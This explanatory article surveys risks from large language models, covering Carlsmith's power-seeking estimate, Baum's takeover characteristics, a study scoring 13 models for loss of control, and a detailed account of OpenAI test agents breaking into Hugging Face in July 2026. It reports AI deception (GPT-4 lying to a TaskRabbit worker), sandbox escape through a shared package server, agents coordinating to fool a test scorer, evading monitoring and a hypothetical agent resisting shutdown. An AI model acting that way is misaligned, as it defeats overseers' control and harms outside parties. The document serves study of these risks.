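# Risks of large language models: existential risk, malicious use and high-stakes advice

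## The three categories and how they differ

Large language models are the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers, companies and governments worry about them for three different reasons. First, humanity might permanently lose control of very capable AI systems. Second, fraudsters, propagandists and harassers can use the models to target people. Third, people who mean no harm can suffer badly when they act on a model's wrong answer about their health, a lawsuit or their savings. Public debate often groups these concerns under the name "AI risk", although the evidence for them and the remedies differ a great deal.

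### Language models, general-purpose models and agents

A large language model is a program that continues or answers text. Developers first train it on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. As it makes predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts its weights, a huge set of internal numbers, so that later predictions improve. In a second stage, developers reward the answers that people prefer. Many models now also handle images and use software tools.

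Large language models are trained to continue text that includes sonnets, business letters and medical textbooks. This training produces a single set of weights that can write any of them on request, without separate components for poetry and medicine. As a piece of writing, a scam email is a polite business letter with a false sender, and a list of possible diagnoses is a paragraph in the style of a textbook. The same model can write either one, depending on the user's instruction.

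Fluency of this sort does not guarantee truth. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) observed that the statistical methods behind the models are poorly suited to distinguishing correct statements from incorrect ones. When a model presents false content as fact, such as a court case that never took place, most people in the field call it a hallucination, though "fabrication" is a plainer word.

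A general-purpose model is built for many kinds of task, rather than designed or submitted for approval for a particular profession or use. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, distinguishes a model from the system built around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat window, web access and other components. Safeguards are measures that prevent or limit harmful output or action. A developer can train the model itself to refuse certain requests, or add filters and monitoring to the system.

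An agent is a model set up to take a series of actions with tools, with little human direction between steps. A chatbot that drafts a letter to a landlord leaves the tenant to read and send it, while an agent with access to the tenant's mailbox sends the letter itself. Bengio and colleagues point out that people have fewer chances to step in before an agent's failure does damage.

### Three sources of harm

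The threefold division goes by where the harm comes from.

In loss of control, the harm comes from the system's own conduct. AI systems act outside anyone's control, and there is no clear way to regain it. For example, a shipping firm might tell an agent to keep its booking site online at all times. When engineers try to switch the agent off to repair a fault, they might discover that, without anyone asking it to, it has locked them out and copied itself to servers at a dozen other companies, where new copies appear faster than anyone can delete them.

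With malicious use, the harm comes from a user who wants to hurt or deceive others, and it can happen even when the model does its task well. For example, a man might copy the membership list from a choir's website and have a model write each singer a friendly note that claims to be from the treasurer and asks for this year's fee to be sent to a new bank account.

High-stakes deployment is the use of a model where a wrong answer can cause someone to lose their health, liberty, rights or savings. The harm comes from error, not from bad intent by the user or the company that runs the model. For example, a woman who takes a blood thinner asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The chatbot says yes, and she ends up in hospital with internal bleeding.

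Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It is mostly associated with loss of control, but not every loss of control is existential. The runaway booking agent might cause only expensive damage. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that malicious use could also threaten humanity's survival, for example through a terrorist with an engineered virus.

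The choir fraud is therefore a mild case of malicious use, a category that also includes cyberattacks and weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

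### How published classifications draw the lines

There is no standard list of AI risks, and the published lists categorize them differently. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Weidinger and her co-authors, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, sorted 21 risks into six areas. Hendrycks and his co-authors, of the Center for AI Safety, considered only catastrophes and traced them to four sources: malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. In *The AI Risk Repository*, a project based at MIT, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents and sorted them both by cause and by domain. The *International AI Safety Report* has three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

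| Classification | Loss of control | Malicious use | Costly errors in honest use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Outside the scope | Malicious uses | Misinformation harms; overreliance under human-computer interaction harms |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue AIs | Malicious use | No heading of its own |
| Slattery and colleagues, by domain | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Malicious actors and misuse | Misinformation; human-computer interaction; AI system safety, failures and limitations |
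| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunctions | Malicious use | Malfunctions |

The 2021 and 2023 lists overlap in little except malicious use. Weidinger and colleagues expressly excluded risks that depend on capabilities several years away, including superintelligence, but they included bad medical and legal advice under misinformation. Hendrycks and colleagues devoted a chapter to rogue AIs but did not cover harm to individuals from bad advice, such as a patient taking the wrong dose. They labeled one of their four sources of risk "accidental", but they meant accidents at the organizations that build and run AI, such as the leak of a dangerous model.

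The causal half of the MIT scheme comes closest to the threefold division. Slattery and colleagues classify each risk by which entity causes it (a human, an AI system, or something mixed or unclear), whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The choir fraud is human-caused and intentional. The ibuprofen answer is unintentional, and its cause is either the AI system or the interaction between the system and a trusting user. The runaway booking agent is harder to classify, but it would probably count as AI-caused and intentional, because Slattery and colleagues count a risk as intentional when it is the expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and an AI system can pursue a goal.

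The AI Risk Repository attributes 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to human decisions. These figures are shares of entries in other people's lists, and the repository does not record how likely or severe each risk is, so they don't measure actual harm.

Bengio and colleagues class both unreliable advice, such as a bad answer about a painkiller, and the loss of human control over machines as malfunctions. They define reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends, and a system that escapes its operators fails that test almost completely. The grouping is therefore defensible, even though the two harms seem very different. Neither requires malicious intent, and both arise because developers often cannot explain a model's behaviour, foresee particular failures or show that they will not occur. Some of the remedies are also the same, such as monitoring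 what a system does and limiting what it can access.

There are still good reasons to treat the categories separately. Language models give bad advice every day, and doing so takes no special ability. Severe loss of control would require a system that could defeat the people and tools supervising it. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time could not do this. A pharmacist can also catch a wrong answer about ibuprofen, whereas in a loss of control the system has stopped the person who would catch the error from acting.

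### All three concerns in one document

OpenAI had already brought the three concerns together in 2023 in its *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the new model's dangers and safeguards. The card covers twelve risk areas and draws on tests by more than 50 outside experts.

To assess the risk of losing control of GPT-4, OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) early access to the model. ARC placed it in a simple program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this agent, with a little money and a cloud server, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. The agent was ineffective at this. In a smaller task that became famous, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, asking them to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked, half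 joking, whether a robot was writing. The model denied it and claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC's negative result deserves some caution because ARC could not train the model further for the task and did not have the version that OpenAI released.

One malicious use the testers examined was phishing, in which messages trick people into handing over passwords or money. GPT-4 was poor at identifying targets, but it drafted convincing messages once a tester gave it background on the target.

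The GPT-4 System Card discussed the risks to honest users under hallucination and overreliance. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding fabrications about the world at large. But OpenAI warned that fabrications can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because users who find it accurate on familiar subjects begin to trust it on unfamiliar ones. OpenAI's usage policy at the time prohibited using its models to offer legal or health advice.

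The tests also showed that the kinds of errors that endanger patients can hinder malicious users. Fabrication made GPT-4 less useful to propagandists, and the model's factual errors could have delayed or sabotaged somebody who wanted to build a weapon. Making a model more accurate therefore reduces the harm from honest use but, unless other safeguards improve as well, probably increases what a malicious user can do with it.

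### What the division leaves out

Many serious objections to language models fit none of the three categories. A model may describe or treat some groups of people worse than others. It may reveal personal data from its training text. Employers may use it to replace staff, and the few companies that own the best models may gain a great deal of power. Most of these harms can occur without a system escaping human control, a malicious user or a single identifiable mistake. For example, a translator can lose her livelihood because the model translates well.

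Slattery and colleagues have separate domains for discrimination, privacy and socioeconomic harm. Bengio and colleagues cover jobs under systemic risks, but they dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. That choice of scope is not evidence of how much these problems matter.

### Four questions for every case

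Four questions make it possible to compare incidents as different as a break-in by an agent, a fake treasurer and a bad answer about a painkiller. Who, if anyone, intended the harm? What did the model add to the means people already had? How often does the harm occur? Who could have prevented it?

Intent determines who will cooperate with a remedy, as well as bearing on blame. The woman with the sore knee has good reason to read a warning on the screen, but the choir fraudster will look for a model without safeguards. He may well find one among the open-weight models, which anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues explain that users can remove the safeguards from such a model more easily, and that the developer cannot recall it after release.

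More than one party could usually have prevented the harm. In the ibuprofen case, the developer could have trained the model better, the company offering the chatbot could have referred questions about drugs to a pharmacist, and the woman could have called her doctor.

A model's marginal risk is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. OpenAI reported an early test that made a similar comparison. Testers put questions about acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. But research is one of many steps. An attacker would still need materials and laboratory equipment, and the testers did not estimate how likely anyone was to try.

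Marginal risk depends heavily on what would have happened without the model. The chatbot made the woman worse off if she would otherwise have asked a pharmacist, but its answer changed nothing if she would have swallowed the tablet without asking anybody. Across all users, a health chatbot might even have a negative marginal risk if it mostly replaces worse sources. Comparison with a world without advanced AI hardly works for loss of control, because in that world there is no advanced AI to lose control of. The only useful comparison is with the AI systems that already exist.

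Even that comparison can mislead. Bengio and colleagues, discussing the marginal risk of open-weight models, warn that small increases can accumulate. If each of ten successive releases raises some risk by 5% over the previous one, no single increase looks alarming, but together they raise the risk by about 63%.

How often a harm occurs is usually the hardest thing to find out. Most of the evidence consists of reported incidents. The OECD keeps a database of them, and the monthly number involving AI-generated content has risen significantly since 2021. This could mean that the average use has become more harmful, that many more people use the models, or that journalists have started looking for such incidents.

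To choose between these explanations, we need to know how often people use the models. Suppose newspapers report 500 cases of harmful drug advice from chatbots in a year. That is one reported case per 10,000 questions if people asked five million questions about drugs, but one per ten million if they asked five billion. Bengio and colleagues estimate that 700 million or more people use leading AI systems every week, but that figure doesn't show how many questions they ask or how many of those are about drugs. Some developers have begun to publish data on how people use their products. Hardly anyone can count the uses of open-weight models that run on private computers.

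The numerator is also uncertain. Victims of fraud and sexual abuse often stay silent out of embarrassment or fear of further harm, so reported cases understate the real number by an unknown amount. Surveys avoid part of this problem. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Such a survey can estimate the share of people affected, which a collection of news stories cannot, but it does not measure the share of image requests that are abusive.

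A permanent loss of control has never happened, so there is no rate to estimate. Anyone judging its likelihood has to rely on arguments about future systems and on tests of much narrower behaviour, such as ARC's tests of GPT-4.

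## The argument that language models could become an existential risk

The argument is mostly about future systems and has four steps. Developers train AI systems to carry out long tasks, and some of these systems may pursue aims nobody intended. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference, so such a system would tend to gather resources and avoid correction. A capable enough system could then defeat people's attempts to correct it. If it did so on a large enough scale, the result could be permanent.

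### How the steps connect

Developers cannot write an aim directly into a model's weights and can only reward results that look right. A phone company that wants contented customers, for example, might train an agent by rewarding it for every complaint it closes. An agent that wears callers down until they give up would earn the same reward as one that resolves their complaints, and the company may not notice which kind it has built. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, expects this problem to be general, because developers select systems for behaviour they can measure and do not directly control or understand the objectives behind it.

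The shipping firm's runaway booking agent illustrates the second step. The agent cannot keep a website online if engineers switch it off, so locking them out and keeping spare copies of itself both help it complete the task. It has reason to do both even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Money, computing power and freedom from retraining would help with nearly any other long task too.

Carlsmith doubts that a very intelligent system would recognize that its aim was foolish and drop it. He points out that if programmers build a system to lose at chess, greater intelligence will not make it conclude that it ought to win.

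The third step separates this risk from industrial accidents. A system with aims of its own might hide from the people trying to remove it and plan around them, which spilled nuclear material cannot do, though it is also hard to clean up. The outcome would depend on how the system's abilities compared with theirs. Whether the problem was permanent would also depend on how far the system had spread. Engineers can wipe a dozen servers, but if a system had copies almost everywhere, they might have to shut down the internet to get rid of it.

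Some writers support the argument by analogy with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans, a more intelligent species. They conclude that humans should hesitate before building something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith finds the analogy suggestive but well short of conclusive. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that produces advanced AI.

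### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI risk. He broke the argument into six premises about the period to 2070 and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. The premises concern systems that make and carry out plans, understand reasonably well what they could do with more power, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.

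| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
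| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. The biggest reductions come from the third and fifth premises. On the third, he thought ordinary testing would expose many dangerous systems before release, and companies would have good reasons not to deploy a system they could not trust. On the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but far short of disempowering everyone. Governments and companies might well react before the harm grew that large. Nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer plants, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans.

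The total is the product of the probabilities of the six premises, so it changes in proportion to each one. A reader who accepts Carlsmith's other figures but lowers the fifth premise from 40% to 5% gets a total of about 0.6%. A reader who changes only the third premise, doubling it to 80%, gets about 10%. These totals differ by a factor of sixteen, although the two readers agree on four of the six premises. When Carlsmith tried low and high values throughout, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

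The method has biases. People rarely assign a probability close to 100%, so every extra premise tends to lower the product. Carlsmith tried to check for this by recasting the argument in three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again arrived at about 5%. But he admitted that this proved little, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. The product is also a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could occur even if one of the premises were false. He also warned that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

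In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10% but did not revise the six original figures, so readers cannot tell which premise he had come to think more likely. In 2025 he left the foundation for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he gave a double-digit probability that the kind of technology Anthropic builds will destroy humanity's future.

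These numbers are estimates, not measurements, and Carlsmith called the original ones subjective and unstable. They are mainly useful for showing where two people disagree. Someone who thinks 5% is absurdly high should be able to say which premise has been given too high a probability.

### Baum's comparison with actual language models

*Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) examined how close existing language models had come to being capable of a takeover, whereas Carlsmith considered systems that might exist by 2070. Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, defined a takeover as an event that leaves humans effectively powerless to determine their own fate and ends in catastrophe. He used earlier writing, mainly a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to list seven characteristics that an AI system might need for a takeover, and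 then looked for each one in the models of the time.

| Characteristic | What Baum found |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification (improving its own abilities) | Proof of principle in narrow areas such as coding, but industrial research by people drove the real advances |
| Strategizing | A major weakness, and arguably the most important gap |
| Social manipulation | Substantial promise, including some skill at deception |
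| Hacking | Useful to human attackers, but little sign of autonomous operations |
| Technology research | Useful to human scientists, but not able to develop powerful technology alone |
| Economic productivity | Some promise, limited by fabrications and poor planning |
| Dangerous goals | Unresolved |

The first six determine whether a system could take over, and the seventh whether it would do so with catastrophic results. Baum wrote the risk as *R* = *P*<sub>T</sub> × *P*<sub>K</sub>, where *P*<sub>T</sub> is the probability that a system is able to take over and *P*<sub>K</sub> is the probability of a takeover catastrophe given that ability. He did not estimate either number. He judged *P*<sub>T</sub> to be low, perhaps very low, for the models of 2024, but did not call it zero because the list might be wrong and because a model could in theory hide what it can do.

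His evidence on strategizing included a small test of GPT-4. Researchers asked it for a sentence that would still make sense with its words in reverse order, as "Alice likes Bob" does, and it answered "We need both to survive". He took such failures as signs that the models could not plan ahead.

Baum found reasonable arguments both for and against the idea that a language model would have dangerous goals. Training rewards a model for picking the right next piece of text, and a system that pursued this single-mindedly might seize the world's computers to do it better. But a model that had learned only statistical patterns in text might have no conception of the world, and so no goal of seizing anything in it. This second argument offers little reassurance, because such a model probably could not take over anyway, and one that did understand the world might have dangerous goals.

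Several of these findings are now out of date. Baum's main doubt about hacking was that language models served only as tools for human attackers, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos among systems with frontier-level skill at offensive hacking and recommends continuous monitoring in case such systems could power agents that conduct cyber operations entirely on their own. On strategizing and self-improvement, Bengio and colleagues reported progress during 2025 in agents and in the automation of AI research. They also cited experiments in which models could tell a test from real use, or cheated on tests and learned to hide their plans to cheat.

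A system could have more of Baum's characteristics without having all of them at the level a takeover would require. Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems fell short, but their evidence dates from before December 2025, so their judgement does not cover Claude Mythos or the July break-in. The Singapore Consensus repeated the judgement in August 2026, but it cites Bengio and colleagues for the point, which makes it more an endorsement of their view than a new assessment. The newer evidence concerns separate abilities, such as breaking into a computer or deceiving a supervisor, and nobody has shown a system combining them to escape human control permanently.

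How those abilities will develop is even less clear. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is too little evidence to determine whether and how they would lead to a loss of control, or at what threshold governments should make precautions mandatory. Baum proposed that in this situation governments should watch for increases in the characteristics on his list and, if they saw warning signs, take stronger measures, possibly including a halt to further research. The increases in hacking and planning abilities since 2024 are the kind he had in mind, although he did not say what level should lead to a halt.

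### The slower route

Carlsmith's estimate covers only the risk from systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. It leaves out cases in which AI empowers the wrong people or does harm without seeking power. The Singapore Consensus adds that somebody might deliberately release a highly autonomous system. People might also gradually give up control.

A country could hand so many decisions to language models that taking them back would do too much harm, even if no model had locked anyone out. Its ministries might first let models draft their budgets, then approve routine spending, and later negotiate with the models that run the ministries' suppliers. Each handover would save money, and officials could easily reverse the early ones. But after twenty years, the officials who knew how to do the work would have retired, and switching the models off would stop pension payments and hospital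 deliveries within days.

Baum described a similar sequence for the whole economy, in which automation first brings large profits and eventually leaves people without the resources they need to survive. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argued that employers and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people for labour, taxes and consent. If AI systems supply most of what people now supply, institutions will depend less on people and could gradually stop serving their interests, even though voters and customers still formally have a say.

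*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system undermines the people supervising it, from passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising it meaningfully. Its method comes from industries where accidents kill people. One lesson of the method is that a system can become dangerous even when every component works as designed. Testing each of the ministries' models for hidden aims would therefore miss this kind of danger.

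Nobody in this scenario intends harm, and almost anyone involved could prevent it early by keeping trained staff and a working manual alternative, but doing so costs money. A firm that pays people to check every decision may lose customers to one that does not. Carlsmith made the same point about any safety method that is slower or more expensive than the risky alternative. Laws that bind all competitors would remove that disadvantage within one country, but not between countries.

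The slower route is also the hardest part of the case to test. Its first stages look the same as ordinary, useful automation, and societies already depend on things they could not quickly give up, such as electricity. The new element would be dependence on systems that make the decisions, including decisions about how far to trust such systems. There is no agreed way yet to measure when such dependence has gone too far.

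### Two objections

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity rather than with a new species that might escape human control. Electricity took decades to transform industry because factory owners had to rebuild their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that laboratories may invent new AI methods quickly, but hospitals, banks and courts adopt them slowly, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. An agent would have to perform well at many smaller jobs before anyone let it run a power grid. One that interpreted its instructions in absurd ways, or took resources it did not need, would fail at those jobs and never be given the grid. If such an agent were put in charge anyway, its operators would still have standard engineering protections, such as restricted access, monitoring and emergency shut-offs.

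This objection is serious, and it might justify a much lower figure for Carlsmith's fifth premise. Slow adoption gives people time to see small failures and correct them. The usual reply is that good behaviour in small jobs is weak evidence about a system that understands its situation. Carlsmith suggests that a system with long-term aims might behave well long after its release, because openly seeking power would not yet be worth the risk of detection. He also expects some companies and governments to be much less careful than others, so a few reckless developers may matter more than the caution of the average hospital.

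Both replies are about sudden takeovers. The objection that adoption will be slow has less force against the slower route, in which people lose control through adoption itself. If ministries take forty years instead of twenty to hand over their decisions, citizens have longer to object but may still end up with as little control. The disagreement is then over whether people will keep meaningful control as they adopt the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that they will, while Kulveit and colleagues see strong pressures against it.

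Other critics think language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that "scaling is not enough", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that the underlying method has fundamental limits. On this view, training a model on more text with more computing power makes it better at imitating what people write but does not give it the understanding of the world it would need to carry out a long plan against opposition. Baum reviewed this debate and found researchers divided. He leaned towards the critics and expected the risk from language models to remain low.

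Even if language models never reach human-level intelligence, that may offer only limited protection. Carlsmith's first premise requires only a system that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power. Developers can also combine language models with other methods. Baum noted that by 2022 Meta researchers had already joined one to a planning program to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. And some of the expected obstacles have not stopped progress so far. Baum cited a projection that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2026, but capabilities continued to improve in the tests that Bengio and colleagues reviewed. A limit on what language models can do would be reassuring only if it lay below the level at which they become dangerous, and neither side knows where that limit is.

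### Scoring 13 models for loss of control

Researchers cannot safely wait for a real loss of control before studying it. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict it from smaller tests. They borrowed the idea from criminology that harmful conduct requires a motive, the ability to act on it and weak supervision, and applied it to 13 frontier models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and several from Chinese companies.

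Huang and colleagues gave each model 29 kinds of task and combined the results into three scores between 0 and 1, for misaligned motives (such as self-preservation), harmful capabilities (such as hacking) and evading monitoring. Then they multiplied the three scores. A hypothetical model with 0.4 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.5 for evasion would score 0.12. As in Carlsmith's calculation, one low value pulls down the product, so a model that is very good at hacking but has no misaligned motives scores close to zero. The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. Huang and colleagues regard this as below a level that might enable loss of control, but they had no actual case on which to base that level.

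To test whether the score predicts behavior, they built 20 simulated scenarios with 20 variations each, 400 cases in all. In one, an agent short of memory on a shared computer could shut down a rival program to free some. A case counted as a failure only if the agent completed the harmful act and a second model, GPT-4.1, didn't notice it when reviewing the record. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84 between a model's score and its average failure rate (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none).

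That is a strong correlation, but it is based on 13 data points. By a standard approximation, the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.54 and 0.95. When Huang and colleagues compared individual scenarios as well as models, the correlation fell to 0.57, so the scores accounted for about a third of the variation in failures. The score is therefore better at ranking models than at predicting what a given model will do in a given situation. Some of the agreement may also come from the study's design, because the same team built each scenario around three of the tendencies it had measured separately.

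GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its stronger tendency to evade monitoring. If they are right, developers can reduce the risk without making their models less useful. They retrained one of the smaller models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, on the motives for which it had scored worst and told the monitor which tricks to expect from it. Its failure rate fell from 32% to 22%, with little loss of general ability. That rate is still high, though the scenarios were designed to produce failures.

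Some prompts went further and urged or even instructed the agent to do the harmful thing. A failure in those cases may show obedience to a bad instruction more than an aim of the model's own, which makes it at least partly a malicious-use risk. The failure rates also can't show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary work, or whether they could defeat real security teams. GPT-4.1 was a fairly weak guard, and the developers of the three American models have since replaced those models with more capable ones.

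Any test of this kind could also fail to detect a model that behaves well only because it recognizes that it is being tested. Such a model would behave well in both the small tasks and the simulated scenarios, so its score and its failure rate would both be low, and the correlation between them would look just as strong. The models scored an average of 0.71 on situational awareness, which includes recognizing when somebody is monitoring them, compared with 0.21 on sabotage and 0.18 on deliberately underperforming.

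## The Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026

Huang and colleagues studied loss of control in simulations, where the agents could not harm anyone outside the test. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to attack it, and OpenAI did not connect them with the break-in until 20 July, nine days after it began.

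Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three outside researchers learned from the agents' own records. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

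### What OpenAI was testing

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a particular weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that block dangerous cyber work for customers. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement on the incident that it also used models that were less likely to refuse.

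As a safety measure, each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer with no direct access to the internet or to other agents. But all the agents could install software from the same package server inside OpenAI.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public in a version with more safeguards.

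Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym estimates that nobody can attack 30–40% of its programs through the intended weakness. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. An agent could stop once it finished a feasible task, but agents with impossible tasks kept looking for other ways to pass, and the agents with the most computing time searched furthest.

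### The warnings before July

Accounts of the incident begin on different dates because they count different events as the start.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents in training use the server to reach the internet |
| 26 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator control of the server; the period open to the outside investigators begins |
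| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cyber tests on a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes the connection public |

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents going online without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network. The staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

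The agents carried on until they overloaded the server on 4 July. OpenAI then found that they had taken administrator control of it. The company rebuilt the server, which erased the agents' messages, and closed the route the agents had used. It resumed testing on 7 July, with the same kind of agent still working on the same impossible tasks and still able to access a shared server. According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the outage did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

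### The message board and the attack

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help on a board that other agents could read. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so these 1,200 were at most about 6% of the total. They organized themselves quickly. When the first agent had nearly used up the computation OpenAI allowed it, it passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger allowance. The new agent gave out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. The agents also developed ways to reserve shared resources and to veto one another's plans. They seemed to follow these rules sensibly in many cases,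 but one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, got no reply and went ahead.

Some agents put the group ahead of their own tasks. Some experiments were likely to make the agent running them fail, so coordinators looked for volunteers and pressed them to keep their promises. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated, then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

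On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, it extracted private information from Hugging Face's servers. By that afternoon, another agent was running its own commands on them. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join, and about 700 took part in all. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined.

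A fairly small share of the agents OpenAI launched joined the board, but almost all of those that did also joined the attack. A company that tested its agents one at a time could therefore conclude that such behaviour was unusual and badly misjudge what a group would do.

The agents ran commands on 41 of the systems that process datasets for Hugging Face, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some private data. They used a computer belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, as a base. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators picked out as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended the agents' runs, but don't know what it was.

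Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, before either company had linked it to OpenAI. Meanwhile, agents had turned to OpenAI's own research network and gained administrator control of a cluster of computers, which set off the alert of 19 July. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response.

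OpenAI's announcement on 21 July left much unexplained. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for details of the hack and $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

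### Why the agents did it

OpenAI first explained the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. The outside investigators concluded that the agents didn't need Hugging Face for that, because within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task.

The agents had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. An agent with an impossible task could not have obtained it in the approved way, so the agents set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. They hoped Hugging Face held records of earlier tests that would help.

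To test this explanation, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely, and the two motives overlap. The scorer was probably the main reason the agents joined, but stealing answers was also a motive.

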